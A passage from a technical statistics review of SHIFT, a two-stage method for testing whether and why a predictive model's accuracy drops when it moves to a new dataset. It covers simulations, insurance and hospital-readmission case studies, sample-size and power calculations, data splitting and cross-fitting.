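Singh and colleagues compared the first stage with two existing tests on data with ten features. Only cases with extreme values of the first feature shifted. In the version with outcome shift, these cases made up 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by just 0.5 points. The existing tests use kernels, which measure how similar two cases are, to detect any difference between the datasets. Because these tests have no tolerance, the researchers set SHIFT's to zero. The table gives the share of simulated datasets in which each test correctly rejected its null hypothesis.

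| Shift in the subgroup | SHIFT | Kernel conditional independence test | Maximum mean discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Covariate | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

The paper's caption gives the number of datasets behind these rates as 25, but 94% of 25 is not a whole number. The rates and their confidence intervals are consistent with 50 datasets. For outcome shift, the intervals are 0.42 to 0.70 for SHIFT and 0.16 to 0.40 for the better rival, so SHIFT's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the design favours SHIFT because neither rival searches for a subgroup.

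The sample size is also unclear. The main text gives 8,000 cases in each dataset, split in half. The appendix gives 2,000 for this comparison, because the kernel tests are slow, with 20% for fitting and 80% for testing. The appendix is more specific and probably correct. If so, the target dataset had only about 31 cases from the affected subgroup for fitting and about 125 for testing. A power of 0.56 is much more impressive with those numbers than with the 312 in each half that 8,000 cases would provide.

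Detecting that a harmed subgroup exists proved easier than identifying who belongs to it. Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT recovered the true subgroup with 73.7% accuracy for outcome shift and 41.9% for covariate shift. If accuracy here means the share of cases classified correctly, a detector that placed no one in the subgroup would have scored about 92% for outcome shift.

The paper also reports that the Type I error rate stayed within 5% in simulations with 50 datasets at each sample size. Fifty datasets are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. A test with a true rate of 10% would reject in two or fewer of them about 11% of the time, and a test with a true rate of 5% would reject in five or more about 10% of the time. With 1,000 datasets, the standard error of the estimated rate would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 3. The simulations could still reveal a large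 failure, such as the plug-in test's false detection of outcome shift.

The second stage did well with 8,000 cases in each dataset. In one design, the first feature's coefficient in the outcome model fell from 0.8 to 0.2 and the second's from 0.5 to 0.4, a change too small to matter at a tolerance of 0.05. SHIFT flagged only the first feature as an explanation, while a parametric regression flagged both. In the covariate-shift design described earlier, two features shifted, but one had almost no influence on the outcome. SHIFT flagged only the other, while a standard test for a difference between two distributions flagged both because it doesn't use the loss.

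### Insurance and readmission

In the first case study, Singh and colleagues used US census data to train a neural network that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it on 3,166 people in Nebraska, using 34 features, and applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points, and the first stage found harmed subgroups for both kinds of shift. The subgroup for outcome shift made up 50.6% of the target, and its accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Accuracy fell by a large amount for people who were unemployed or whose parents were outside the labour force.

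For the second stage, they sorted the features into five groups and found that demographic variables could explain both shifts. Feng and colleagues had studied the same two states and found that annual income contributed most to outcome shift. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the methods differ. Feng and colleagues ranked variables by how much of the variation in the fall in performance each explained, and allowed every candidate to depend on age, sex and race from the start. SHIFT tests only whether a group of variables is sufficient, and its demographic group was large, with 15 of the 34 features.

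Singh and colleagues then used the result to repair the model. They refitted it on 2,000 more people from Louisiana, using only the original prediction and the demographic variables, and applied the new version only to the marked subgroup. In a separate test sample of 2,440 people, the AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.748 (interval 0.728 to 0.768). Retraining the model on all features for everyone gave 0.730 (0.710 to 0.750), so the intervals for the two repairs overlap. In another subgroup, full retraining gave an AUROC of 0.418 (0.246 to 0.592) and the targeted repair 0.664 (0.468 to 0.836). These intervals are very wide, and the comparison is biased towards the targeted repair because they found that subgroup by looking for people whom retraining had harmed.

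The second study concerned readmission among patients with heart failure. The source data came from 7,468 patients at an academic hospital, and the target data came from 6,515 patients at a safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in the subgroup for covariate shift, which made up 41.8% of the target. The leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift was the number of emergency department visits, the feature the model relied on most.

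A variable that explains both shifts may have changed its meaning, as in the earlier example of the failed link between customer tables. When Singh and colleagues checked the data preparation, they found that the two hospitals' visit counts came from different extraction procedures. After they corrected this, the covariate test was no longer significant. That does not prove that the remaining fall is within the tolerance, but the study shows that the tests can help people find a fault by narrowing the search to one feature.

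The first stage can also handle text. Singh and colleagues represented each online comment as 768 numbers and compared a toxicity classifier's accuracy on comments that mention women with its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women, but the test found a subgroup in which covariate shift had lowered it by more than 5 points. Comments in that subgroup more often discussed politics, race and identity. The p-value for outcome shift was 0.83. Singh and colleagues could not run the second stage because the individual numbers have no clear meaning.

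### When failing to reject counts as a finding

The analyst raises an alarm in the first stage by rejecting a null hypothesis, then flags a variable as a possible explanation in the second stage by failing to reject one. A small sample makes rejection less likely, so the analyst raises fewer alarms but flags more variables.

The candidate based on sex is wrong because the rise is confined to patients with kidney disease. Suppose the detector marks exactly those patients and the analyst holds out half of the target cases. With 400 target cases, the test would fail to reject, and so would flag sex, about 73% of the time. With 2,000 cases it would flag sex about 25% of the time, and with 10,000 almost never. If the analyst used 400 cases to test five variables as irrelevant as sex, the test would typically flag three or four of them, along with kidney disease.

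A flagged variable may be irrelevant even with unlimited data. In the original example, without kidney disease, the new error rates depend only on whether a case is routine or complex, which the source risk already captures. Every candidate includes the source risk, so every variable, including sex, is a sufficient explanation. SHIFT's charts can also mislead here because, in the second stage, they use the p-value as the strength of a flag. A high p-value may mean that a candidate fits well or that there are too few cases to detect a poor fit.

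The flagged variables are better understood as a confidence set, a list that should contain the true explanation with a probability of at least 95%. In *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models*, Battey, García Rasines and Tang (2025) recommend such sets for regressions with many possible variables. The analyst reports every small model that the tests do not reject, instead of picking one. They warn that genomics researchers, who must first shortlist the variables, may exclude the true model if they test models on the same data they used for the shortlist.

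De Bortoli, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection confidence sets for time series models*, found that the size of a confidence set shows how informative the data are, since noisy data leave many models in the set and informative data only a few. They also note that an irrelevant variable typically appears in about half of the surviving models, because adding it to an adequate model does no harm. They therefore pay special attention to surviving models that contain no smaller surviving model. An analyst using SHIFT could do the same, because if emergency visits alone are sufficient, a larger set of variables that includes them adds little.

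SHIFT's guarantee applies only if the true explanation is among the candidates. In addition, the 5% is a share of all datasets, but analysts see the second stage's list only when the first stage rejects. If the first stage rarely rejects, the true explanation could be missing from more than 5% of the lists they see.

Singh and colleagues accept surplus candidates to avoid missing a possible repair, and they expect an expert to check the flagged variables before anyone changes the model. This is reasonable when checking takes little effort, as it did for the emergency visits, where overlooking the variable would have left the fault in place. It is less helpful when the tests flag nearly every candidate. Reporting how many candidates the tests excluded would show whether this happened.

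### Reversing the null hypothesis

To show that a variable is a sufficient explanation, the analyst needs an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the variable leaves more than τ unexplained in some subgroup, and the analyst accepts the explanation only if the test rejects that null. More data then make it easier to confirm a good explanation, whereas in SHIFT more data only make it easier to rule out a bad one.

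Economists have debated the same choice for difference-in-differences studies, which compare how outcomes change over time in a treated and an untreated group. These studies assume that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the treatment. Researchers often test for different trends before the treatment and take a non-significant result as support for this assumption. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) argues that such a result does not imply that the trends are the same, and proposes equivalence tests instead. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) describes these tests as reversing the burden of proof.

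An equivalence version of SHIFT's second stage could not rely on one learned subgroup. Finding a large unexplained fall in one subgroup is enough to exclude a candidate, but finding none there does not show that the other subgroups are fine. Cherian and Candès likewise distinguish flagging groups that a model harms from certifying that it performs adequately. For certification, they compute bounds that hold for all groups at once, and they use a stricter guarantee because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. In one simulation, they checked prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 1,275 ranges of the feature, they could certify coverage of at least 80.2% for every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% for every range of length 2. The bounds are looser for smaller groups.

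*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also covers certification and flagging, and replaces the bootstrap with a faster calculation. An analyst would have to extend either method to scores that contain fitted nuisance functions before using it in SHIFT's second stage.

The greater obstacle is the amount of data. Even ignoring errors in the candidate model, the analyst would need about 600 held-out target cases from a single subgroup, chosen in advance, for an 80% chance of showing that the unexplained part of its error rate is below 0.05. This assumes that the error rate is 40% and that none of it is actually unexplained. The running example has 200 held-out target cases in total, and covering every subgroup would take many more than 600.

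An equivalence test can also fail to reject, and the review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that analysts then have no clear guidance on what to do. An analyst could run both kinds of test and sort the candidates into excluded, confirmed and undecided. With 400 target cases, the analyst would exclude sex only about a quarter of the time and would almost always leave kidney disease undecided.

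## What a small target sample can show

When the analyst holds out half of the running example's data, 200 target cases and 5,000 source cases remain for the test. That is enough to measure the covariate shift term fairly precisely, but not the outcome shift term.

### The precision of each term

If the analyst knew Z0 and π exactly, the one-step estimates would be simple averages over the held-out cases. With n1 and n0 counting only those cases, their variances are

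Outcome shift: Var1(ℓ − Z0)/n1 + Var0(π(ℓ − Z0))/n0

Covariate shift: Var1(Z0)/n1 + Var0(π(ℓ − Z0) − ℓ)/n0

Var1 and Var0 are variances over the target and source populations. The same formulas hold in large samples with fitted functions if both functions converge to the truth and the product of their errors is negligible.

For routine target cases, ℓ − Z0 has a mean of zero and a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. For complex target cases, its mean is 0.10 and its variance is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The variance within the two kinds averages 0.165, and the difference between their means adds 0.0025, for a total of 0.1675. The weighted source residuals have a variance of 0.8 × 0.625² × 0.09 + 0.2 × 2.5² × 0.21 = 0.29. The corresponding figures for the covariate term are 0.01 and 0.11.

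| Term | Estimate | Variance from target | Variance from source | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 0.05 | 0.00084 | 0.00006 | 0.030 | −0.009 to 0.109 |
| Covariate shift | 0.06 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.0085 | 0.043 to 0.077 |

The covariate term is clearly above zero. The interval for the outcome term includes zero, and also twice the true value.

The covariate term is much more precise because its estimate doesn't use the target's outcomes. Each target case contributes its expected source loss, 0.10 or 0.30, which varies far less than an observed loss of 0 or 1. A hospital can therefore learn fairly accurately how much harder its patients' outcomes are to predict, but still not know whether similar patients have different outcomes there.

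### Which additional data help

More source data would barely improve the estimate of outcome shift, because 94% of its variance comes from the 200 target cases. Doubling the target sample to 400 would reduce the standard error from 0.030 to 0.022.

Unlabelled target cases cannot replace labelled ones here. At best they would remove the 0.0025 that comes from not knowing the exact mix of routine and complex cases, but the 0.165 that comes from the outcomes would remain. For the covariate term, however, unlabelled cases are as useful as labelled ones. With 5,000 held-out target cases, labelled or not, the standard error of that term would fall from 0.0085 to 0.005.

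Source data matter more when overlap is poor. For example, if the transplant patients, whose density ratio is 250, have an expected source loss of 0.30, they raise the variance of the weighted source residuals from 0.29 to about 2.9 and the standard error of the outcome term from 0.030 to about 0.038. Doubling the held-out source cases would lower the standard error to 0.034. These figures are optimistic, because 5,000 source cases would include only one transplant patient on average, and a normal approximation is unreliable when so much depends on one person.

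### Is a test easier than an estimate?

Singh and colleagues say that hypothesis tests are often more feasible than estimates when data are limited, because the tests answer simple yes-or-no questions. They recommend their own tests particularly for target datasets too small for "point-identifying performance shifts".

For a single difference chosen in advance, such as the average outcome shift, there is no such advantage. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null when

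estimate − 1.645 × standard error > τ

The left-hand side is also the lower 95% confidence bound, so the test and the bound are the same calculation. In the example, the bound is 0.05 − 1.645 × 0.030, or about 0.001. With a tolerance of zero, the test narrowly rejects even though the two-sided interval in the table includes zero, because the interval splits the 5% error evenly between two sides and the test puts it all on one. The bound is more informative than the test because it shows the result for every tolerance.

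Sample-size calculations can understate how many cases a test needs. Detecting an outcome shift that exceeds the tolerance by d with 80% power takes about 0.1675 × (2.49/d)² held-out target cases, where 2.49 is the sum of 1.645 and 0.84, the normal quantiles for the 5% level and 80% power. Estimating the shift with a 95% interval that extends w either side takes about 0.1675 × (1.96/w)² cases. These formulas ignore source noise, but the last column of the table allows for the noise from 5,000 held-out source cases.

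| Aim | Target cases, unlimited source | Target cases, 5,000 source cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 0.05, τ = 0 | 410 | 480 |
| Detect a shift of 0.05, τ = 0.02 | 1,150 | 1,900 |
| Estimate the shift to within 0.05 | 260 | 280 |
| Estimate the shift to within 0.025 | 1,030 | 1,600 |

Estimating a shift to within 0.05 takes 260 cases, fewer than the 410 needed to detect a shift of 0.05. Estimating it to within 0.025 is more ambitious and takes 1,030. Adding a tolerance to the test greatly increases the number of cases it needs, because that number depends on the distance between the true shift and the tolerance, and quadruples when the distance is halved.

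With the 200 held-out target cases in the example, the test has about a 51% chance of detecting the shift of 0.05 when τ is zero. (The last column also shows that source data stop being negligible once the target sample is large. Moving from 5,000 source cases to an unlimited number saves only about 70 target cases in the first row, but nearly 600 in the last.)

### Finding harm without finding its boundary

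The claim about small samples is more convincing for subgroups. SHIFT's first stage is an omnibus test, which checks for many possible kinds of harm at once. Singh and colleagues argue that such a test needs less data because it doesn't have to identify the entire harmed subgroup.

Suppose τ is zero and the detector marks exactly the complex cases. The held-out data then include 100 marked target cases with a true rise of 0.10, and the test has 62% power. If the detector instead misses a fifth of the complex cases and wrongly marks a fifth of the routine ones, there are still 100 marked target cases, and the true rise among them is 0.08. Power falls only to 51%. A detector that makes this many mistakes would be a poor guide for treating individual patients, but it is good enough to show that a problem exists.

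This is an advantage over estimating the change for every kind of patient, but not over testing a subgroup chosen in advance. If doctors had named complex cases as a concern before seeing the data, the analyst would not need to use any target cases to identify that subgroup, so all 200 complex target cases could go into the test, and power would be about 85%.

Singh and colleagues report that SHIFT can detect changes with as few as 500 cases. With a minimum subgroup share of 5%, a subgroup could then contain only 25 cases, so they recommend setting the minimum share high enough that each subgroup has at least 100 cases. That means a minimum share of 25% for a target of 400 cases, or 5% for a target of 2,000.

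Their figure of 25 is the number of cases before the split, and the 100 presumably is too. An even split would leave 50 of those 100 cases for the test. If the source error rate in the subgroup were 20%, 50 cases would give 80% power only to detect a rise of about 17 percentage points or more. Testing on all 100 would lower that threshold to about 12 points. These figures assume a tolerance of zero and ignore source noise, so the recommendation is closer to a bare minimum than to a comfortable sample.

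The evidence for small targets is also limited. The result with 500 cases comes from simulations in which the shift affected the whole population, so it doesn't show that SHIFT can find harm confined to a subgroup of 25 cases, the minimum share of 5%. The insurance and readmission studies had target datasets of 12,000 and 6,515 cases, so their smallest subgroups would have contained 600 and about 325 cases, well above the recommended 100.

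### Imprecision and failure of identification

The phrase "point-identifying" conflates two problems, lack of identification and imprecision. In statistics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data from the same populations would determine its value. The outcome shift in the running example is identified, but the 200 held-out target cases give only an imprecise estimate of it. Four times as many cases from both datasets would halve the width of the interval.

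Suppose instead that a tenth of the target patients had transplants and that the source hospital never treats such patients. As noted earlier, E1[Z0] could then lie anywhere in a range 0.10 wide. If the other 90% are half routine and half complex, that range is 0.18 to 0.28. If the overall target loss is still 0.25, outcome shift is between −0.03 and 0.07.

Even a million target cases would not narrow that range. Testing doesn't solve the problem either, because the data are compatible with no harm at any sample size. A test that rejected the null here would depend on the outcome model's extrapolation to kinds of patients absent from the data used to fit it.

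### Measures that cannot be negative

For some measures, a confidence interval does not give a valid test, even with a large sample. One way to explain a fall in performance is to measure how much of its variation between patients a variable accounts for. This measure is zero if the variable explains nothing and positive otherwise, so the null hypothesis lies at the edge of the possible values. Hudson (2023) explains in *Nonparametric inference on non-negative dissimilarity measures* that when the true value is zero, the influence function is also zero, so the usual normal approximation no longer describes the estimate's error.

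The example can show what goes wrong. Let D be the rise in the error rate for complex cases minus the rise for routine ones, here 0.10. Since half of the target is complex, the variance of the rise across cases is D²/4, so measuring the variation amounts to estimating D². Let a be the estimate of D from the fitting half and b the estimate from the held-out half. The plug-in estimate is a². The slope of the square at a is 2a, so the one-step estimate is a² + 2a(b − a), and its error is

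2a(b − D) − (a − D)²

The first part is sampling noise in the held-out half, and the second is the error that remains after the correction. If D is well away from zero, the noise shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the remaining error as 1/n, so the remaining error soon becomes negligible relative to the noise. If D is zero, a is only noise and both parts shrink as 1/n, so the remaining error never becomes negligible.

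The standard error, 2|a| times that of b, accounts only for the first part. When the true value of D² is zero, a nominal 95% interval contains it only 92% of the time with an even split, and 83% of the time with a fifth of the data used for fitting. Collecting more data does not change these figures. Most of the intervals that miss zero lie entirely below it, where a square cannot be, so in this simple case a one-sided test would rarely reject wrongly. An analyst who rejects whenever the interval excludes zero would still reject too often.

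Singh and colleagues found a similar failure in a published measure of how much a variable explains differences in treatment effects. As the variable's true importance approached zero, the confidence intervals covered the true value far less often than intended. SHIFT avoids this problem because it tests the average excess loss in one marked subgroup, and that average can be negative. The largest excess over all possible subgroups could not be negative, because an empty subgroup has an excess of zero. Sample splitting fixes the subgroup before the test, which also moves the null hypothesis away from the edge of the range of possible values.

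### What splitting costs

Holding out data also has a drawback. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) reproduces the statistician David Cox's 1975 calculation of how large that drawback is. Cox considers m groups of equal size. Under the null hypothesis, every group has mean zero, and under the alternative, one group has a positive mean. The analyst uses a share p of each group's data to choose the group with the largest average, then tests only that group on the rest of its data.

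Cox counted a success only if the analyst chose the right group and the test was significant. Let Δ be the true mean of that group divided by its standard error when the analyst uses all the data. The power is then the product of two probabilities:

Φ(Δ√(1 − p) − k) × ∫ Φ(v)^(m − 1) φ(v − Δ√p) dv

Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, and k is the critical value of the test, 1.28 at the 10% level. The first factor is the chance of a significant result and shrinks as p grows. The integral is the chance that the right group has the largest average, and it grows with p. The table shows the trade-off at the 10% level with ten groups and a strong signal, Δ = 4.

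| Share of data for choosing | Chance of choosing the right group | Chance of a significant test | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Without splitting, the test uses all the data both to choose and to test, corrects the p-value for having picked the best of ten, and has a power of 0.95. Splitting with 40% of the data for choosing gives a power of 0.79, which is 83% of that and close to the efficiency of about 80% that Vovk describes as quite high. The relative loss is larger for weaker signals. With Δ = 2, the power is 0.26 with splitting and 0.37 without, so splitting keeps only 70% of the power. The rise of 0.10 among complex cases corresponds to a Δ of about 2.8 with all 400 target cases, so a small hospital would probably see a relative loss between 17% and 30%.

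The comparison applies only where the unsplit test exists. Cox's ten groups are independent and the analyst lists them in advance, so the correction is a short formula: if the best group's ordinary p-value is q, the corrected one is 1 − (1 − q)^10. No such formula covers a flexible detector that can mark almost any set of patients. For such a detector, the realistic alternative to splitting may be a test with an unknown false-alarm rate. (Letting the two parts exchange roles can recover some of the lost precision.)

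### How much to hold out

In Cox's results, the best share of the data to use for choosing depends on the significance level and the number of groups. In the table above, 60% is slightly better than 40% at the 10% level. At the 1% level, where the test needs stronger evidence, 40% is the best of the three shares, with a power of 0.64 against 0.53 for 60%. With only two groups, choosing is easier, and the best share at the 1% level is 20%, with a power of 0.80.

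The source and target datasets also don't need to be split in the same proportion. To test the average outcome shift, the analyst learns Z0 from the source and uses the target cases set aside for fitting only to estimate π. Holding out 320 of the 400 target cases for testing, instead of 200, would reduce the standard error from 0.030 to 0.024 and raise the power against a shift of 0.05 from 51% to 67%. This would leave 80 target cases for estimating the density ratio, which is adequate with two kinds of case but risky with 27 features, unless the analyst also has unlabelled cases.

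A subgroup test needs more target cases for fitting than a test of the average does, because those cases also train the detector. In the running example, the detector would miss the complex cases about 16% of the time with 200 fitting cases and about 26% of the time with 80. An even split, SHIFT's usual choice, therefore seems reasonable for finding an unknown subgroup, but a test of the average can hold out much more of the target data.

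### Low coverage in small samples

All of these calculations assume that fitting adds negligible error. Simulations suggest that this assumption can fail even at sample sizes well above the example's. In *Outcome-adapted Automatic Debiased Machine Learning*, Waagepetersen, Risom and colleagues (2026) estimated the average effect of raising a treatment by one unit, using neural networks for both nuisance functions and only four other features. They used n cases for fitting and another n for the estimate, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. All six methods they compared gave 95% intervals with too little coverage at n = 500 and n = 1,000. Coverage was close to 95% at n = 1,500 and n = 2,000.

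These sizes count only one half of the data, so a dataset of 2,000 cases was still too small. In nearly every case, bias was small compared with the spread of the estimates, which suggests that the standard errors understated that spread. The figures do not carry over directly to a test of outcome shift, where the analyst fits the outcome model on thousands of source cases and only the density ratio depends on a small sample. Still, 200 target cases with dozens of features are far from the conditions in which these intervals worked.

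A harder simulation resembles the problem of estimating E1[Z0] more closely. The task was to estimate the average outcome of a whole population when some outcomes were missing, just as the outcomes that target patients would have had at the source hospital are missing. Some kinds of case were very unlikely to be observed, which corresponds to poor overlap. For both methods that Waagepetersen and colleagues examined most closely, the normal intervals had too little coverage at every sample size up to 2,000, and for one method the undercoverage was especially bad in the larger samples.

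Waagepetersen and colleagues had more success with a bootstrap that refits every model on each of 200 resamples of the whole dataset. With n = 2,000, it brought one method's coverage to 95%, but coverage at smaller sample sizes remained too low. They recommend this bootstrap despite the computing time. SHIFT's multiplier bootstrap does not refit the models, so it leaves out the variation that comes from fitting them.

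### Buying precision with assumptions

An analyst who cannot get more target cases can sometimes get a more precise estimate by making additional assumptions. Waagepetersen and colleagues prove that discarding features can improve precision if the remaining features predict the outcome equally well and leave the same amount of unexplained variation. The best features to discard are those that differ between the groups without affecting the outcome.

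Weekend discharge was such a feature in an earlier example, accounting for 30% of the source and 60% of the target. Including it in π would multiply the variance of the weighted source residuals by 1.43. This would hardly matter in the running example, because so little of the variance comes from the source. It would matter more with many such features, which together can make two similar hospitals appear to have few comparable patients.

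A stronger assumption reduces the noise from the target outcomes themselves. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, assume that only a few features have changed their relation to the outcome. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model and adds a correction:

g(E1[Y | X]) = s(X) + δ1X1 + … + δKXK

Here s(X) is the source model's prediction and g is the scale on which the correction applies, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst fits the coefficients δ on the target data with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. The analyst therefore uses the small sample to estimate only a few changes instead of a whole new outcome model.

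If a of the K coefficients are truly non-zero, the total squared error of the fitted coefficients is at most of order a × log(K)/n1. With n1 = 400 target cases and two changes among 27 features, this bound is about 0.016, ignoring constants. An ordinary regression that estimates all 27 changes has an error of order K/n1, or about 0.068.

Lyu and colleagues tested several versions of their method on medical records with simulated outcomes, so that they knew which features had shifted. One version gives each feature a synthetic copy that has no relation to the outcome, and compares the feature with its copy. This guards against false discoveries without holding out data, but the analyst has to model the features well enough to make realistic copies. On records of seriously ill patients, this version found over half of the shifted features with 100 target cases and over 85% with 500. They measured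 these rates at the point where 5% of unshifted features were wrongly included, which an analyst could not locate without knowing which features had shifted. They also created the shifts on the same scale as the correction, which favours their method.

The assumption may often be roughly right. Lyu and colleagues studied 87 comparisons between US states in which an income model performed worse in the second state. They could recover 90% of the lost performance with a correction that used fewer than half of the features, and many comparisons needed fewer than 5%. When more than 60% of the features had shifted, SGShift also ranked them better than rival methods did. However, SGShift tests something different from SHIFT, because a feature's relation to the outcome can change without raising the loss enough to matter to the hospital.

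In the running example, if the analyst assumes that the error rate on routine cases has not changed, only the rise among complex cases needs estimating, and the standard error of the outcome term falls from 0.030 to 0.026. But if the error rate on routine cases has in fact risen from 10% to 15%, the true outcome shift is 0.075, while the estimate would still be 0.05 on average. The analyst could check the assumption on the 100 held-out routine target cases, but a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that rise only about 40% of the time.

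## Cross-fitting and repeated splits

With a single even split, 200 of the running example's 400 target cases are used only for fitting, even though target cases are scarce. Cross-fitting uses all 400 in the test. Each part of the data serves once as the test set while the analyst fits the functions on the rest, and the final estimate is the average of the results.

### The algorithm for two datasets

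Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, set out the procedure for a single sample. For the outcome shift term, which involves two samples, it becomes:

1. Divide the source cases at random into K equal folds. Separately divide the target cases into K equal folds, and pair source fold k with target fold k.
2. For each k, fit Ẑ0 and π̂ on all the cases outside pair k. Any tuning or choice of features also uses only these cases.
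3. Compute the one-step estimate on pair k, which is Ê1[ℓ − Ẑ0] − Ê0[π̂(ℓ − Ẑ0)] with both averages taken within the pair.
4. Average the K estimates.
5. Compute the standard error as √(V1/n1 + V0/n0). V1 is the variance of ℓ − Ẑ0 over all the target cases, and V0 is the variance of π̂(ℓ − Ẑ0) over all the source cases. Each case's score uses the functions fitted without it.

With five folds, each fit uses 8,000 source cases and 320 target cases, and each test uses the remaining 2,000 and 80. After five rounds, each of the 400 target cases has been in a test once. The standard error of the outcome shift term is √(0.1675/400 + 0.29/10,000) = 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the single split. The 95% interval around the estimate of 0.05 runs from 0.009 to 0.091, so it now excludes zero. With a tolerance of zero, the power of the one-sided test rises from 51% to 76%.

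Each of the five separate estimates uses only 80 target cases, so it is much less precise than this, with a standard error of about 0.047. The highest and lowest of the five will typically differ by about 0.11, which does not indicate a problem. An analyst who averaged the five standard errors would report 0.047 instead of 0.021 and lose the benefit of cross-fitting.

Kennedy explains why the smaller standard error is valid in large samples, even though each case tested in one fold also helps to fit the functions for the other four. The error in each fold's estimate has the three parts described earlier: sampling noise, the reuse term and the average fitting error. The sampling noise involves only the true functions, so averaging it over the folds gives exactly the noise of an estimate from the whole dataset. The reuse term in each fold has mean zero and becomes negligible, because the cases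 tested in that fold were not used to fit its functions. The fitting error left after the one-step correction is a product of two errors, as before. If this product is negligible in each of a fixed number of folds, it is also negligible in their average.

### Why the datasets are divided separately

If an analyst pooled the 10,400 cases and divided them at random, each fold would have 80 target cases on average and usually between 65 and 95, which is tolerable. With a target of only 20 cases, there would be about a 6% chance that some fold had none. Dividing the source and target cases separately avoids this. It also keeps the ratio of source to target cases at exactly 25 in every fit, so the factor n0/n1 in the density ratio stays the same.

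Dividing the samples separately does not balance rare kinds of case across folds. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 target patients had transplants but only 2 of the 10,000 source patients did. There is a 20% chance that both of those source patients land in the same fold. When that fold is the test set, the analyst has to fit Z0 and π without any source transplant patients. With an even split, the chance that both land in the same half is 50%. Zivich and Breskin (2020), in *Machine learning for causal inference*, call such cases random violations of positivity, the causal term for overlap. They warn that the problem may be hard to notice when the analyst divides the data many times.

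Hu and Lei's rank test compares every source case with every target case, so using only matched pairs of folds would lose most of the comparisons. Chen and Lei's (2024) improved version of the test, in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, therefore combines every source fold with every target fold and fits the functions for each combination on cases outside both folds. Five folds of each dataset give 25 combinations, and so 25 rounds of fitting. The outcome shift term doesn't need every combination, because it is the difference between a target average and a source average.

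Chen and Lei also correct for errors in the estimated density ratio, which were the source of the false alarms in Hu and Lei's simulations. The correction requires estimating another function, and the test is valid only if the errors in the fitted functions shrink fast enough together. The score used for ranking does not have to meet this requirement, so a poor score still reduces the test's power without making it invalid.

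### How many folds

More folds leave more data for each fit. In the example, each fit uses 200 target cases with two folds, 320 with five and 360 with ten. Moving from two folds to five reduces the standard error of π for complex cases from 0.19 to 0.15, and moving to ten reduces it only slightly more. The number of folds hardly affects the precision of the final estimate, because every case is tested once regardless.

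Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds worked better than two in their simulations and applications. The theory assumes that the number of folds stays fixed as the sample grows, so it does not cover leaving out one case at a time.

Small folds cause difficulties when the estimate is a ratio. The estimated excess loss in a marked subgroup, for example, divides by the share of cases that the detector marks. If that share is 5%, a fold of 80 target cases contains about four marked ones on average, and there is an 8% chance that at least one of the five folds contains none. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe two ways of combining folds. In DML1, the analyst computes an estimate in each fold and averages the estimates. In DML2, the analyst pools the scores from all folds and solves for a single estimate, which here means dividing one total by another. The two methods give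 the same result for a simple average over folds of equal size. For other problems, Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend DML2 because its denominator is more stable.

### The effect on the treated

The algorithm above is almost the same as a standard one in causal inference. To estimate how a treatment changed the outcomes of the people who received it, researchers need to estimate what those outcomes would have been without it. They do this using data from untreated people with similar features. A hospital that wants to estimate E1[Z0] has the same statistical problem.

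| Causal inference | Comparing two datasets |
|---|---|
| Treated or untreated | Target or source |
| Outcome | Loss, ℓ |
| Expected outcome without treatment | Z0(x) |
| Propensity score | Classifier's probability, c(x) |
| Odds of treatment | Classifier's odds, π(x) × n1/n0 |
| Average effect on the treated | E1[Z1 − Z0] |
| Average effect on the untreated | E0[Z1 − Z0] |

The formulas match exactly. Let D be 1 for target cases and 0 for source cases, and let q be the target's share of the pooled data, n1/(n0 + n1). In this notation, the estimate that Chernozhukov and colleagues give for the effect on the treated is the average, over the pooled cases, of

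D(ℓ − Z0)/q − (1 − D) × c/(1 − c) × (ℓ − Z0)/q

Averaging over all n0 + n1 cases and dividing by q is the same as summing and dividing by n1. The first part is therefore the average of ℓ − Z0 over the target. The second part is the sum of the source residuals times the odds, divided by n1. Since the odds are π × n1/n0, this equals the source average of π(ℓ − Z0). Analysts therefore don't need to apply the sample-size factor separately, a step they can easily forget or do twice. The causal standard error also reduces to the one in step 5.

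An analyst can therefore use causal software for this test, entering the dataset as the treatment and the loss as the outcome. The analyst needs to request the effect on the treated, because many programs also estimate the average effect over everyone, which in the example means all 10,400 pooled cases. Since 96% of these are source cases, that average is 0.021, close to the effect on the untreated (0.02) and well below the effect on the treated (0.05). Estimating it also requires an estimate of Z1 and gives large weights to the target cases, 41 for each routine case and 11 for each complex one.

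The outcome shift term shares a formula with causal inference, but interpreting 0.05 as the effect of being treated at the target hospital requires assuming that patients with the same recorded features would have fared equally well, on average, at the same hospital. This would be false if the target hospital admitted sicker patients and the records did not show how sick they were. The term would still be 0.05, and it would still correctly describe how much more often the model errs at the target hospital on patients with the same recorded features. Kennedy points out more generally that the statistical theory applies to quantities defined by the data's distribution, whether or not the causal assumptions hold.

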